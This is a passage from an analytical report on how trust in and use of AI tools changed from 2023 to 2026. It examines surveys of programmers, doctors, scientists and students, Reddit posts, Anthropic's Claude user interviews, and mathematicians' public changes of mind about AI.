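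If none of the 16% who rejected AI had a favourable view of it, the 60% who were favourable would make up 71% of the remaining 84%, almost the same as the 72% in 2024. If a fifth of those who rejected AI still thought well of it, the figure would be 67%. Similarly, if nobody trusted AI's accuracy without using it, 42% of users trusted it in 2025, compared with 43% the year before. Opinion among users probably did get somewhat worse, but the published falls of 12 and 10 points are almost certainly too large.

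Trust in AI's accuracy may have grown among programmers as a whole. In 2024, Stack Overflow asked only AI users whether they trusted it, and those who did made up 27% of all respondents. In 2025, 33% of all respondents trusted it. The overall share therefore rose, unless at least 16% of the non-users in 2024 would also have said they trusted AI.

The change in who was asked does not explain the whole decline. Among people learning to code, favourable opinion of AI tools fell from 72% to 53%. About 80% of the learners in 2025 used the tools or planned to, so even if every favourable answer came from this group, at most 66% of it was favourable. Favourable opinion among users and planners therefore fell by at least six points.

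Many programmers also use AI despite distrusting it. In 2025, 46% of respondents distrusted its accuracy and only about 22% did not use it, so at least about 24% used AI they distrusted. A separate 2025 survey of people who write in Solidity, a language for blockchain programs, found that 88% used AI at least monthly and 45% distrusted its output, so at least 33% did both.

None of these surveys represents programmers in general. Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) explains that Stack Overflow promotes its survey mainly through its own website, blog and email list, so frequent visitors are more likely to take part. Responses have also fallen by about two thirds from the 90,000 that Stack Overflow (2023) announced. ADTmag's *Stack Overflow Survey* (2026) reports that the 2025 survey drew 49,009 responses within four weeks, while the 2026 survey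 drew 37% fewer in seven weeks.

The direction of this bias is unclear. Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026) reports that 64% of people visit the site less for simple questions. Programmers who now take those questions to a chatbot are less likely to see the survey, so it may be losing some of AI's heaviest users. But people tired of hearing about AI may also skip a survey that asks so much about it.

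### From 31% to 87%

In 2026 Stack Overflow announced that more than 87% of respondents had some trust in AI's output, up from 31% the year before, but it had replaced the question. In 2025 it asked how much people trusted the accuracy of AI output, with answers from "highly trust" to "highly distrust". In 2026 it left out the word "accuracy" and offered answers with conditions attached.

| Answer in 2026 | Share |
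|---|---|
| Trust it when I can easily verify the output | 48.0% |
| Trust it for many tasks, but not important work decisions | 16.3% |
| Trust it for low-risk work tasks only | 16.3% |
| Do not trust it for most work tasks | 12.3% |
| Trust it for many tasks, including important work decisions | 6.6% |
| Not sure, or do not use AI tools | 0.5% |

Stack Overflow got 87% by adding up every answer that expresses trust under any condition. A programmer who thinks AI-written code is wrong about half the time, and therefore tests all of it before using it, would probably have chosen "somewhat distrust" in 2025. In 2026 the same programmer, with the same opinion and habits, could choose the first answer in the table and so move from the 46% who distrusted AI to the 87% who trusted it.

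The most popular answer may not describe trust at all, since a programmer who can easily check the output has little need for trust in Lee and See's sense. Such a programmer accepts AI as a source of drafts but does not necessarily expect them to be right.

The 2026 survey also dropped the neutral answer. The four answers that Stack Overflow published for 2025 add up to 78%, and most of the other respondents presumably neither trusted nor distrusted AI. In 2025 they counted as not trusting AI. In 2026 they had to choose another answer, and four of the five substantive answers counted as trust. Stack Overflow writes in *Getting ready for 2026 results* (2026) that the neutral option was new in 2025, but its results show that 27% chose a neutral option in 2024.

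It would be just as unsound to conclude from the same table that trust fell, by comparing the 23% of respondents who trusted AI for many tasks, with or without important decisions, with the 33% who trusted its accuracy in 2025. The 2025 figure is itself uncertain, since Stack Overflow has given it as 33%, 31% and 29% in different places. Stack Overflow also announced in 2023 that 48% trusted AI's accuracy, although the figures on its blog add up to 42%. Prosus (2024), which owned Stack Overflow, described the 43% of 2024 as a one-point rise, which fits the lower number.

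Trust may really have grown in 2026. Only 12% of respondents said they did not trust AI for most work tasks, and many programmers had begun to give it longer tasks. In a smaller Stack Overflow survey in April 2026, 59% used AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little or no human intervention), compared with 31% in 2025. But to measure a change in trust, Stack Overflow would have needed to ask a random half of its respondents the old question and the other half the new one.

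The small rise in favourable opinion, from 60% to 62%, has a similar weakness. About 14,400 people answered that question in 2026. Roughly the same number answered the question about trust, and only 74 of them chose "Not sure / I do not use AI tools". Either few non-users reached these questions or most of them picked another answer. If few reached them, the 2026 figure should be compared with the one for users in 2025, up to 76% of whom were favourable, and opinion may have fallen.

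The new question describes 2026 better than the old one, though. Only one programmer in 15 trusts AI with important decisions, and their use of it is consistent with this. When programmers work with AI, 67% use it to generate code in areas they know well and 61% to debug, but only 20% to deploy, operate or repair live systems. A mistake on a live system can do more harm than a bad draft of code, for example by stopping a company's customers from paying.

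### Doctors

The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) gives results for American doctors in three years.

| Year | Doctors surveyed | Use AI in their practice | See an advantage for patient care | More excited than concerned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1,081 | 38% | 65% | 30% |
| 2024 | 1,183 | 48% | 69% | 35% |
| 2026 | 1,692 | 72% | 76% | 37% |

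The association's press release, *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows* (2026), says that 81% of doctors use AI in their practices. The full survey labels this figure "awareness or use", and it includes the 9% of doctors who were uncertain which AI tools their practice offered. Doctors who are unsure whether a tool exists are unlikely to be using it knowingly, so the correct figure is 72%.

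Doctors' opinion of AI improved as their use of it grew, which did not happen among programmers or the general public. The rise in excitement since 2024 could be due to chance, but the rise since 2023 probably is not. The association warns that the survey waves are not strictly comparable. In 2026 it added two uses of AI to the list doctors could tick and began counting partly completed questionnaires. These changes could explain some of the increase in use, but are unlikely to explain all 24 points in two years.

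The growth was uneven across tasks. Between 2024 and 2026, the share of doctors who used AI to summarise medical research and standards of care rose from 13% to 39%, and the share who used it to summarise patients' charts rose from 12% to 28%. The share who used it to help with diagnosis rose only from 12% to 17%. Most of the new use is thus in reading and paperwork, and 73% of doctors thought that AI could improve their wellbeing by reducing administrative work. People may accept AI more easily when it takes over the part of their job they like least.

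These questions measure attitudes, and the three waves contain no repeated measure of whether doctors expect AI's output to be correct. The 2026 survey also covered what would help bring AI into doctors' practices. Of the respondents, 88% said it was important that a trusted body had validated a tool's safety and efficacy and monitored it over time, and 86% said it was important that their practice and records supplier vouched for data privacy. Recommendations from colleagues mattered less. When asked which regulation would most increase their trust, 31% chose clear rules on legal liability. Such rules would make relying on a tool less risky for doctors by establishing who is responsible for a mistake, though they would not make the tool more accurate.

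Doctors also worried that relying on AI would erode skills. While 28% were seriously concerned about losing their own, 70% were about medical students and trainees. Early-career doctors were more likely to worry about their own skills (35%) than doctors with over 30 years in practice (21%).

### Scientists

Scientists took up AI even faster, but their expectations fell. *AI Adoption Jumps to 84% Among Researchers* (2025) presents results from the academic publisher Wiley's second ExplanAItions study, which surveyed 2,430 researchers in August 2025. The share using AI had risen from 57% to 84% in a year, and the share using it for research and publication tasks from 45% to 62%. The share concerned about errors and invented information rose from 51% to 64%. In 2024 researchers believed AI already outperformed people in more than half of the uses Wiley listed, but in 2025 they believed this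 of only 30%.

Wiley thinks that researchers corrected their expectations once they had used the tools. This is plausible, because AI systems did not get worse during that year. It is also consistent with the 85% who said that AI had made them more efficient, since a researcher can find a tool useful and still realise that it outperforms people at fewer tasks than they had imagined. But Wiley did not follow the same people, so some of the change could come from a different mix of respondents. Wiley also supplies content to AI developers and so benefits from good news about AI, although the finding of lower expectations is not especially flattering.

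*AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a more recent survey by Google, found that nearly half of more than 600 scientists used AI every day. The scientists estimated that it saved them almost seven hours a week, and they put most of that time back into research. But they also reported spending a lot of time verifying AI's output and having a growing backlog of untested hypotheses. When an assistant produces ideas faster than a laboratory can test them, checking becomes the slow part of the work, even if the assistant is quite good. The scientists' estimates of time saved may also differ from what measurement would show.

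In *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) found even more optimism. 98% of respondents expected AI to speed up discovery in their field, though the respondents were scientists who had enrolled in a ChatGPT plan for researchers.

*AI-Assisted Scientific Assessment* (2026), a much smaller study, describes climate scientists who wrote a report with an AI assistant and then answered a questionnaire. All of them thought that AI had at least doubled their speed, and 31% thought it had made them more than ten times as fast. Yet 69% trusted the assistant only partly, 31% did not trust it, and nobody trusted it fully. The scientists also added most of the final report's content themselves. The percentages suggest that about 13 people answered, so the results are weak evidence about climate scientists in general, but they show that people can think a tool saves them a great deal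 of time and still not trust what it writes.

*How Researchers Navigate Accountability, Transparency, and Trust When Using AI Tools* (2026) reports on 15 researchers who described their thoughts aloud as they worked. Eleven found that they had to re-establish their trust in AI repeatedly by checking its output. Some also doubted answers that were accurate but shallow. A survey about accuracy alone could easily miss these doubts.

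### Students and university staff

In *From Novelty to Normalisation*, Gerard, Macleod and colleagues (2026) surveyed people at Ulster University in Northern Ireland every February from 2024 to 2026. Participants rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The yearly totals add up to 2,023, but the abstract gives 1,665 participants because it leaves out 358 responses from staff who do not teach.

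Experience with AI text generators rose in every group, by 0.39 points among students and 0.75 among teaching staff. But between 2025 and 2026, students agreed less that AI has value in education (down 0.28 points) and that people use it there for good and helpful reasons (down 0.26). They also became less confident in teaching material that an instructor had made with AI. Gerard and colleagues suggest that students had discovered the tools' limits, disliked how inconsistently staff used them, or been influenced by the wider public debate about AI.

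Students at Ulster resemble the people learning to code in Stack Overflow's survey, who also became less favorable toward AI as more of them used it. Doctors became more favorable as their use grew. This may be because AI takes over paperwork that doctors are glad to lose, but does the work that students are at university to learn. Students may also feel cheated if they do their own reading and then receive a lecture that a chatbot wrote. Neither survey tests these explanations.

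In all three years, few respondents at Ulster trusted AI to mark assignments. Only about 10% agreed with a statement that they did, and nearly half strongly disagreed. Students and teachers gave similar answers, even though AI marking would save teachers work. All groups generally agreed, however, that AI text tools could benefit students. Neither opinion changed by a statistically detectable amount over the three years, although respondents gained experience with AI.

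The evidence about teachers is thin. Between 35 and 74 teaching staff from one university took part each year, too few to reveal a modest change of opinion. Gerard and colleagues also contradict themselves about students' support for restrictions on AI in coursework. They write in their discussion that it fell, but their table and results section show it rising by 0.25 points. The table is more reliable because it gives the actual estimates.

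### Does use come before trust?

Use of AI tools rose in all four professions, whether or not opinions of AI improved. It rose by 17 points among programmers between 2024 and 2025, with no sign that users trusted AI more, and by 27 points among scientists in a year, while worry about errors increased. Growing use therefore did not always require growing trust.

This does not show that individuals start to use AI before they trust it. Each survey questioned mostly different people each time, and a person may have trusted AI with one small task, tried it, and then used it for more. Average trust among users can also fall even if nobody changes their mind. The first programmers to adopt AI were probably the keenest, and each later group of adopters included more doubters, who brought the average down.

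Trust and use clearly depend on the task. Programmers let AI write code but rarely let it run live systems, and people at Ulster see benefits in AI but not in AI marking. The evidence that trust has become more task-specific over time is weaker. Stack Overflow asked about conditions for trust only in 2026, so there are no earlier answers to compare, and the rejection of AI marking was already firm in 2024. The best evidence for a change is Wiley's finding that scientists now think AI outperforms people in fewer of its possible uses than they did before.

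Ease of checking seems to explain part of the pattern. Programmers can check code by running it, and mathematicians can sometimes have a computer check every step of a proof. But doctors' most common use of AI is to summarise research, and they cannot tell whether a summary has left out an important trial without reading the research themselves. Summaries appeal most to doctors who lack time for that reading, so these doctors may rely on AI for the work they check least.

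### Pressure from employers

Some professionals use AI because their employers want them to. Stack Overflow writes that programmers face a demand to "get onboard or get left behind", and 79% of those learning something new in 2026 wanted to improve their AI skills. Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026), which reports the April survey, found that 40% of programmers who work on whole applications used agents every day, compared with 28% of academic researchers. Stack Overflow also found that people in executive roles helped drive the use of agents. Managers who like AI can require it, though these figures do not show how many do.

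Employers have also held use back. In 2025, 28% of programmers agreed that their company's rules did not allow them to use AI agents, while 41% disagreed. Two years earlier, some companies were announcing bans on ChatGPT at work. Part of the later growth in use may therefore come from employers lifting bans, which let people use tools they already wanted to use. Surveys of use would show the same increase if management had ordered staff to use the tools.

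An employer can also make a tool easier to trust by choosing it and paying for it. Among doctors, 71% were concerned about patients' privacy when they used AI tools from outside their institution, compared with 42% for tools the institution provided. Wiley found that 58% of researchers in companies had AI tools from their employer, compared with 40% of all researchers. Researchers in companies also believed that AI outperformed people in half of the listed uses, compared with 30% overall. This could be because they have better tools, do different work, or tend to speak well of tools their company has bought.

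About three quarters of doctors used AI at least once a week outside work, which suggests that pressure from employers is not the main reason doctors use it. But the question counted AI-assisted internet search and customer-service chatbots, which are hard to avoid, so the figure overstates how many chose to use AI. At work, 85% wanted to be consulted about the adoption of AI or to be responsible for it.

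Rules on AI have not kept up with its use in science. In Wiley's survey, 57% of researchers named a lack of guidelines and training as a main barrier to using AI more. Oxford University Press's *Supporting researchers to disclose AI use with confidence* (2026) reports that 74% of researchers were unclear about when they should disclose using AI. Some researchers who don't disclose it may not know what their publisher expects.

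DORA's *Survey Questions*, from a Google research programme on how software teams work, measure pressure directly by having people rate how mandatory using AI at work feels, from "not at all" to "extremely". Comparing these ratings with the same people's trust in AI would help to separate programmers who choose to rely on it from those who, like the insurance clerk with the daily quota, have little choice.

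## What people say in their own words: online posts and interviews

Online posts and interviews can show why people laughed at AI tools and why some of them stopped. Jokes are a useful starting point because many mocked a specific fault at a known date, so we can check whether the tools still have it.

### What people laughed at

In early 2023, programs that generate images from written descriptions could produce a party photograph that was convincing except for the hands. PetaPixel (2023) described a picture in which a girl held a camera with eight fingers. The Conversation explained that hands in the photographs these programs learn from are often small, partly hidden or holding something, so the programs have few clear examples of five fingers to learn from.

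Within weeks of PetaPixel's article, Midjourney released a much better version of its image generator. Velie (2023), in *AI Image Generators Finally Figured Out Hands*, noted that the new version still made some mistakes. The Independent's *AI has finally figured out how to draw hands* warned that the improvement removed an easy way to recognise fake pictures. Anyone who still tests a suspicious photograph by counting fingers will accept many fakes.

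In May 2024 Google began showing AI-written answers, called AI Overviews, above its search results in the United States, and people mocked their errors. Fortune (2024) quotes the most famous one, which recommended adding "about 1/8 cup of non-toxic glue" to pizza sauce to keep the cheese from sliding off. Google traced such advice to sarcastic forum posts, and an answer about eating rocks to a satirical article (Google, *AI Overviews*). It also said that many of the screenshots in circulation were fake, including one about leaving dogs in cars.

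Google restricted the use of satire and forum posts, but Fortune reported in June that the glue answer had returned, now citing coverage of the joke. Katie Notopoulos, a journalist at Business Insider, made a pizza with glue in 2024 and ate a piece. By the end of 2025 she was using the overviews all the time, as she admitted in *Google AI Overviews had the last laugh this year* (Notopoulos, 2025). That April, they were still explaining sayings she had invented, such as "you can't fit a duck in a pencil". When she tried another fake saying months later, the overview stated that it was not an established idiom.

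The overviews still contain faults that are harder to spot than the advice to put glue on pizza. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* checked 98,020 claims in the overviews and found that the cited pages did not support 11.0% of them. An unsupported claim may still be true, but readers would have to open the cited pages to notice that it is unsupported. According to Gottfried and colleagues, 60% of American adults read AI summaries in search results.

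Two other put-downs concern how chatbots work. A chatbot runs on a language model, a program that learns from a very large amount of text to predict the next word. In a 2021 paper, the linguist Emily Bender, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and two colleagues called such a model a "stochastic parrot", because in their view it strings words together by probability, without reference to meaning. "Autocomplete" compares a chatbot to the phone feature that suggests the next word.

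Both phrases describe something true about how developers train these models, though developers now add further training, for example by rewarding answers that people prefer. Whether such a system understands anything is a philosophical question that greater capability does not settle. But many people also used the phrases to forecast that a program that only predicts words could never work through an unfamiliar problem. Dreyfus had made much the same argument about chess, inferring what a program could not do from how it worked, and the forecast about chatbots has turned out to be about as wrong as his. People still use the insults because the training method has changed less than what the models can do.

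"Slop" became a common word for unwanted AI-generated text and pictures in 2024, when the programmer Simon Willison and others compared it to "spam". The comparison explains why better models have not made the word obsolete. People object to spam because they never asked for it, even when it is well written. People could often recognize early slop by its mistakes, such as malformed hands in pictures. But a fluent article that someone generated in ten seconds to earn advertising money is also slop, and better models make such articles easier to produce.

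The jokes about AI's incompetence also expressed contempt for the way companies sell it. Pixel Envy's *Google’s A.I. Answers Said to Put Glue in Pizza* quotes a writer who complained that companies know their tools are not ready and "feed it to you anyway". Better answers could resolve that complaint, but they strengthen the objection in Platformer's *Google’s AI search setback* that AI answers give people ever fewer reasons to leave Google for other websites. Notopoulos raises the same objection in the column where she concedes that the overviews have improved.

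### 230,000 posts on Reddit

*In Generative AI We (Dis)Trust?* (Pessianzadeh, Sultana and colleagues, 2025) examines trust and distrust of generative AI among Reddit users. The researchers collected nearly two million posts from 39 forums, written between 30 November 2022 and 30 June 2025, and kept about 230,600 that contained a keyword such as "ChatGPT" or "LLM" (large language model). For each post in a sample, five paid readers decided whether it expressed trust in generative AI or the companies behind it, distrust, both or neither. The researchers kept the 2,227 posts on which at least three of the five agreed.

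They used these posts to test several AI models and had the best one, OpenAI's GPT-5.1, label the whole collection for trust in AI. The last two columns of the table compare GPT-5.1's labels with the readers' labels on a test set of 446 posts.

| Label | Posts | Share of all posts | Readers' posts with this label that GPT-5.1 found | GPT-5.1's labels that matched the readers' |
|---|---|---|---|---|
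| Neither | 95,513 | 41% | 65% | 55% |
| Trust | 71,431 | 31% | 80% | 88% |
| Distrust | 60,668 | 26% | 91% | 86% |
| Both | 2,962 | 1% | 15% | 50% |

GPT-5.1 rarely confused trust with distrust, but it often labelled neutral posts as one or the other. Of about 74 neutral posts in the test set, it labelled 16 as trusting and 11 as distrusting. Neutral posts are much more common in the full collection, so these errors distort the overall results more. If the error rates were the same there, a rough correction would give 23% trust, 18% distrust and almost 60% neither. Trust would still lead by about five points, but 74 posts are too few to be certain of that.

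The labels also cover more than trust in the strict sense. In one post labelled as trusting, a student found physics much easier with a cheat sheet from ChatGPT, which sounds more like enthusiasm. In another, labelled as distrusting, a user complained that GPT-4, an OpenAI model, had stopped following instructions that had always worked. That user evidently relied on the model enough to notice the change.

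The balance between trust and distrust changed little over time. In most months, 30% to 35% of posts expressed trust and 20% to 30% expressed distrust. Trust rose in mid-2023, after the release of GPT-4 and Meta's LLaMA 2. Distrust jumped around the time of OpenAI's developer conference in November 2023, but OpenAI's board also dismissed and then reinstated Sam Altman that month. Because distrust of companies counted as distrust, it's impossible to tell from monthly figures which event contributed more to the rise.

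Drexel University's press release for the study, *What Do People Really Think About Generative AI?*, describes it as covering the last four years, but the posts span 31 months and end in mid-2025. As in repeated cross-sections, the steady balance may also hide changes of mind, because newcomers may have brought doubts while earlier doubters lost theirs.

Personal experience was the most common reason for both trust and distrust. Among the other reasons, distrusting posts mentioned the companies more often, while trusting posts more often mentioned a general impression of AI. Almost nine in ten distrusting posts mentioned unreliable output, while just over a quarter mentioned what Pessianzadeh and colleagues call dishonesty, meaning breaking ethical principles that users accept. They conclude that people care more about whether AI works than whether it is ethical. This may be true of these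 forums, but the AI models were poor at recognising several of the ethical concerns, and human readers often disagreed about them.

The choice of posts probably strengthened this result. Nearly half came from r/ChatGPT, where most people presumably use the product, and none of the 39 forums is a general forum for artists or writers. The researchers also discarded posts without any text of their own, such as a picture of a malformed hand posted to mock AI. That must have removed many links and pictures, and it may be why r/technology, a large news forum, supplied only 13 of its 128,322 posts.

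### 80,508 interviews with Claude users

Interviews let a researcher ask about the reasons for a first answer. For *What 81,000 people want from AI*, Anthropic invited everyone with an account for its chatbot, Claude, to an interview during one week in December 2025. It received 80,508 interviews from 159 countries, in 70 languages. A version of Claude conducted the interviews, asking fixed questions and adapting its follow-ups to the replies. In a transcript that one participant published as *anthropic research subject #80,508*, the interviewer introduces itself as an AI from Anthropic and estimates that the interview will take 10 to 15 minutes. Claude then sorted the answers into categories.

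When the interviewer asked what people most wanted from AI, the largest group (19%) hoped to hand over routine tasks and concentrate on more demanding work. Many others revealed a different goal when asked follow-up questions. Some who first asked for help with emails, for example, ultimately wanted more time with their families. Overall, 81% said that AI had already taken a step towards what they wanted.

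The most common worry was unreliability (27%), followed by jobs and the economy (22%) and the loss of human control over decisions (22%). But concern about jobs and the economy best predicted a person's overall opinion of AI. This fits the distinction between trust and approval, since people seem to have judged AI more by what it might do to their livelihoods than by its mistakes.

Anthropic also paired benefits with related harms. For each benefit and harm, it counted how many people mentioned it anywhere in the interview and how many had seen it firsthand.

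| Benefit | Mentioned | Had seen it | Related harm | Mentioned | Had seen it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning | 33% | 30% | Loss of thinking skills | 17% | 8% |
| Better decisions | 22% | 19% | Unreliable answers | 37% | 29% |
| Emotional support | 16% | 13% | Emotional dependence | 12% | 5% |
| Time saved | 50% | 37% | Time savings that prove illusory | 18% | 17% |
| New ways to earn | 28% | 19% | Loss of work or income | 18% | 4% |

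Unreliability was the only concern that people mentioned more often than the benefit it was paired with, and most who mentioned it had experienced it themselves. Nearly half of the lawyers had experienced it, yet lawyers were also the most likely to report that AI had helped them make decisions. People evidently keep using a tool that has misled them. Most people who mentioned illusory time savings had also experienced them firsthand. In a later report on the same interviews, Anthropic quotes a software developer whose managers started assigning harder tasks after AI arrived.

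All of these participants were volunteers who already used Claude. Gottfried and colleagues found that only 6% of American adults did. People who had stopped using Claude because they disliked it were unlikely to take part. Anthropic acknowledges this, and also that the interviewer asked about participants' hopes before asking about developments that would go against those hopes. Some participants may also have been polite because the interviewer was Claude itself. It is therefore unsurprising that Anthropic rated 67% of participants as positive about AI overall.

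A Ukrainian soldier said in an interview that AI friends had pulled him back to life, and a woman in mourning described Claude's unlimited patience. But in Gottfried and colleagues' Pew survey of a random sample, only about one in six chatbot users said that chatbots helped their happiness, and most of the others noticed no effect on it. About six in ten said that chatbots helped their productivity.

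### Programmers who changed their minds, and people who refuse

In COMBINE-lab's *The skeptic's guide to generative AI assisted coding*, a University of Maryland professor whose lab writes software for analysing genetic sequences describes step by step how they changed their mind about the tools after being an outspoken sceptic. Early models either failed the professor's class projects or completed them with code that ought to embarrass an undergraduate. The professor tried again because respected colleagues, some of them former sceptics, had begun to praise the tools.

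The tasks then grew. Within a day, the free version of Claude helped translate part of a program from C++ into Rust, another programming language. An AI coding assistant made a slow step in a second program about five times faster. Claude then took about two days to translate an indexing program that the professor had wanted in Rust for two years. A larger program that matches genetic sequences took about as long. Its new version gave the same results as the old one on all the test data. During the work, one sequence had produced a mismatch, which Claude traced to a rare arithmetic error in the original.

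The professor still had to supervise. Claude replaced an efficient data structure with a slower one for no apparent reason, and the coding assistant introduced a bug that the professor found by hand. These projects were unusually easy to check because the old programs supplied the right answers, so they are weaker evidence of how well the tools would write something new. The professor ends the account by objecting to training models on copyrighted work without credit, and worrying that students will stop learning and that experts will benefit far more than beginners.

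Pessianzadeh et al. found that few Reddit posts cited friends or colleagues, but their GPT-based classifiers assigned each post only one main reason. If the professor's story had been a post, they would probably have classified it as personal experience, even though the professor might not have had that experience without first hearing from colleagues. The finding may therefore understate how often other people persuade a sceptic to try again.

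Max Woolf, a data scientist, reports a similar change. In May 2025 he wrote that he seldom used language models despite long experience with them. In *An AI agent coding skeptic tries AI agent coding, in excessive detail*, published in February 2026, he described newer models completing difficult programming tasks he had expected them to fail. Like the professor, he says his opinion changed because the models improved rather than because he had reconsidered the older ones. The computer scientist Donald Knuth and several mathematicians have also revised their opinions in print.

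Miguel Grinberg, a programmer known for his tutorials, tried the tools as well and explained in June 2025 why they did not work for him. He is responsible for the code he delivers, so he has to review all of it, and reviewing code takes him at least as long as writing it. He also disagrees with comparing AI to a junior colleague, because a junior colleague learns from one task to the next.

Grinberg and the Maryland professor disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Suppose writing code for a task takes four hours, and so does carefully reviewing someone else's code for it. A tool that writes the code instantly then saves no time, however good it is, unless the programmer reviews less carefully. If an older program can check the output in ten minutes, the same tool saves nearly four hours. Someone in Grinberg's position will therefore remain unconvinced by better models until he trusts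 them enough to skip part of the review or finds a quicker way to check.

Other reasons for refusal have little to do with quality. In *Translators’ trust and distrust in the times of GenAI*, Rivas Ginel and Moorkens analysed translators' online discussions and surveyed 252 professionals. Few of them trusted generative AI with the core of their work, and their main concerns included data privacy and job security. Pasting a client's confidential contract into a chatbot may break a promise even if the translation is perfect, and translators who fear for the profession have more reason to worry as the translations improve.

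People who publish such accounts tend to have strong opinions or a dramatic story. Someone who tried a chatbot, found it fairly useful and kept using it has little to write about, so converts and refusers are probably both overrepresented online. In a less dramatic account, Notopoulos says she became better at predicting which questions AI Overviews could answer as she grew used to them. If she is right, her trust is now better calibrated as well as higher, but nobody has tested her predictions.

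People can also remember a change of mind as neater than it was. The Maryland professor maintains that the old criticism was correct for the old models. That may well be true, but it is also what a former sceptic would prefer to remember. In the same account, ChatGPT helped write some highly optimised code that proved useful early on, and the professor noted this success at the time but remained just as sceptical. Woolf's and Notopoulos's accounts depend less on memory because both published their doubts before they changed their minds.

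## Mathematicians, 2023 to 2026: a profession that changed its mind in public

Mathematicians are an unusually clear example of how opinions of AI change. Many published dated statements of their doubts, and other experts can check whether a proof is correct, so readers can compare what these mathematicians expected with what happened. Several prominent mathematicians sharply raised their estimate of AI's abilities within about a year, though many of their colleagues still think it is bad for mathematics.

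### Donald Knuth's two encounters with AI

In April 2023, Donald Knuth, who wrote *The Art of Computer Programming*, thought of 20 questions for ChatGPT and asked a graduate student to put them to the program. Knuth (2023) found the answers "extremely impressive" and thought the prose better than 99% of what people write, but he also found factual errors. ChatGPT stated that *The Haj*, a novel by Leon Uris, has 51 chapters and an epilogue, when it has 77 chapters and no epilogue. Knuth marvelled at how the confident tone made such nonsense believable. He wrote that the topic was "emphatically not for me" and resolved to leave it to others and work on ideas that were "authentic and trustworthy".

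Almost three years later, Knuth announced in *Claude's Cycles* (2026) that an AI model had solved a problem he had been working on for several weeks. The problem concerns a cube of points with m points along each edge. Three numbers, i, j and k, give each point's position. Three one-way streets leave every point, each raising a different one of these numbers by one, and the last point on an edge leads back to the first. Knuth wanted a rule that, for any m above 2, divides the streets into three round trips, each visiting every point exactly once. He had a solution for m = 3, and his friend Filip Stappers had found solutions by computer for m from 4 to 16, but neither had a general rule.

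Stappers gave the problem to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which wrote and ran a series of small programs. On its 31st attempt, about an hour after starting, it produced a rule for odd sizes. The rule adds i, j and k, takes the remainder after division by m, and chooses a street according to whether i, j and that remainder are at the bottom or top of their range. Stappers tested the rule on all 50 odd sizes from 3 to 101, and it worked every time.

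Fifty successes do not prove that the rule works for size 103, so Knuth wrote a proof. For the first of the three trips, he showed that the traveller visits every point with one value of i before moving on to the next. In the first such layer, k goes up by two at regular intervals. Steps of two reach every place on a ring with an odd number of places but only half the places on an even ring, so the argument works only when m is odd. Knuth also proved that exactly 760 rules of this type, including the one Claude had found, work for all odd sizes.

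Claude made little progress on even sizes and eventually could not run its own programs correctly. But within days another of Knuth's correspondents used an OpenAI model to find a rule for even sizes from eight upwards, and a newer model, GPT-5.4 Pro, wrote a 14-page proof that needed no editing. Meanwhile, the mathematician Kim Morrison translated Knuth's own proof into Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Knuth was glad, because he had been "getting more errorprone lately".

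Knuth wrote that he would have to revise his opinions about generative AI "one of these days". He had changed his mind about what AI could do, but there is little sign that he had begun to rely on it. Someone else typed the questions on both occasions, and both times he ended by asking to hear no more about the subject. The two tests also measured different things, since most of the 2023 questions were not about mathematics.

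### Daniel Litt's bet

Daniel Litt is a mathematician at the University of Toronto with a reputation for resisting hype. In March 2025 he bet Tamay Besiroglu, a cofounder of the AI company Mechanize, that by 2030 AI tools would not be able to independently write papers as good as the best few of 2025 at a cost comparable to that of human experts. Litt gave three-to-one odds, which make sense only for someone at least 75% sure of winning. Marginal Revolution's *Daniel Litt on AI and Math* (2026) quotes his statement from less than a year later: "I now expect to lose this bet."

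Papert had complained that Dreyfus never said how well a computer would have to play chess to prove him wrong. Litt did specify a standard, a cost and a deadline. He also judges whether the papers are good enough, which is a weak point, but he has shown no sign of using this to avoid defeat.

Litt's other statements show a gradual change. In July 2025, according to Willison (2025), he asked whether an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis was clearly on the horizon and answered "Obviously not", but warned that some of the obstacles might soon disappear. In January 2026 he told Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, that the open problems AI had solved were about as hard as the easier or middling problems in the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. Soon afterwards a group of mathematicians gave anyone, including AI companies, a week to prove ten results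 from the group's unreleased papers. Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* reports that five of OpenAI's proofs and six of Google's appeared to be correct, though experts disagreed about one of Google's. Litt said the performance was "higher than I expected".

### From "quite safe" to the Riemann hypothesis

Other mathematicians were still confident early in 2026. Computational Complexity (2026), a theoretical computer science blog, quotes Martin Hairer, who won the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics. In February Hairer considered mathematics "quite 'safe'" because he had not seen a language model produce a genuinely new idea. The blogger did not disagree, but admitted having believed a few months earlier that AI had never proved a new theorem. In *Early-stage mathematicians in the age of AI* (2026), a doctoral student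 advised others in March not to worry too much, but added that the advice might be outdated for later readers.

In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, an 80-year-old problem in geometry. In *Use of AI in mathematical research*, released the same month, Etingof (2026) told students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and elsewhere that mathematicians' attitudes to AI ranged from boycott to jubilation, but that they could no longer ignore it.

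In July Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used Claude to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which holds that a certain kind of function can always be reversed. The counterexample fitted into a single social media post, so others could easily check it (Monash Lens, *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’*). People had verified the result by the time Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician in London, woke up the next morning (Roytburg, 2026, *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’*).

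Some observers still thought AI's limits were clear. In August, the Schneier on Security essay *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics* (2026) described AI models as "nowhere near as capable as experienced academic mathematicians". That month, Claude made progress on a problem related to the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. Scientific American cautioned that the hypothesis itself was no closer to a solution. This was a fair reading of the published evidence, though it poorly predicted what happened over the next three months.

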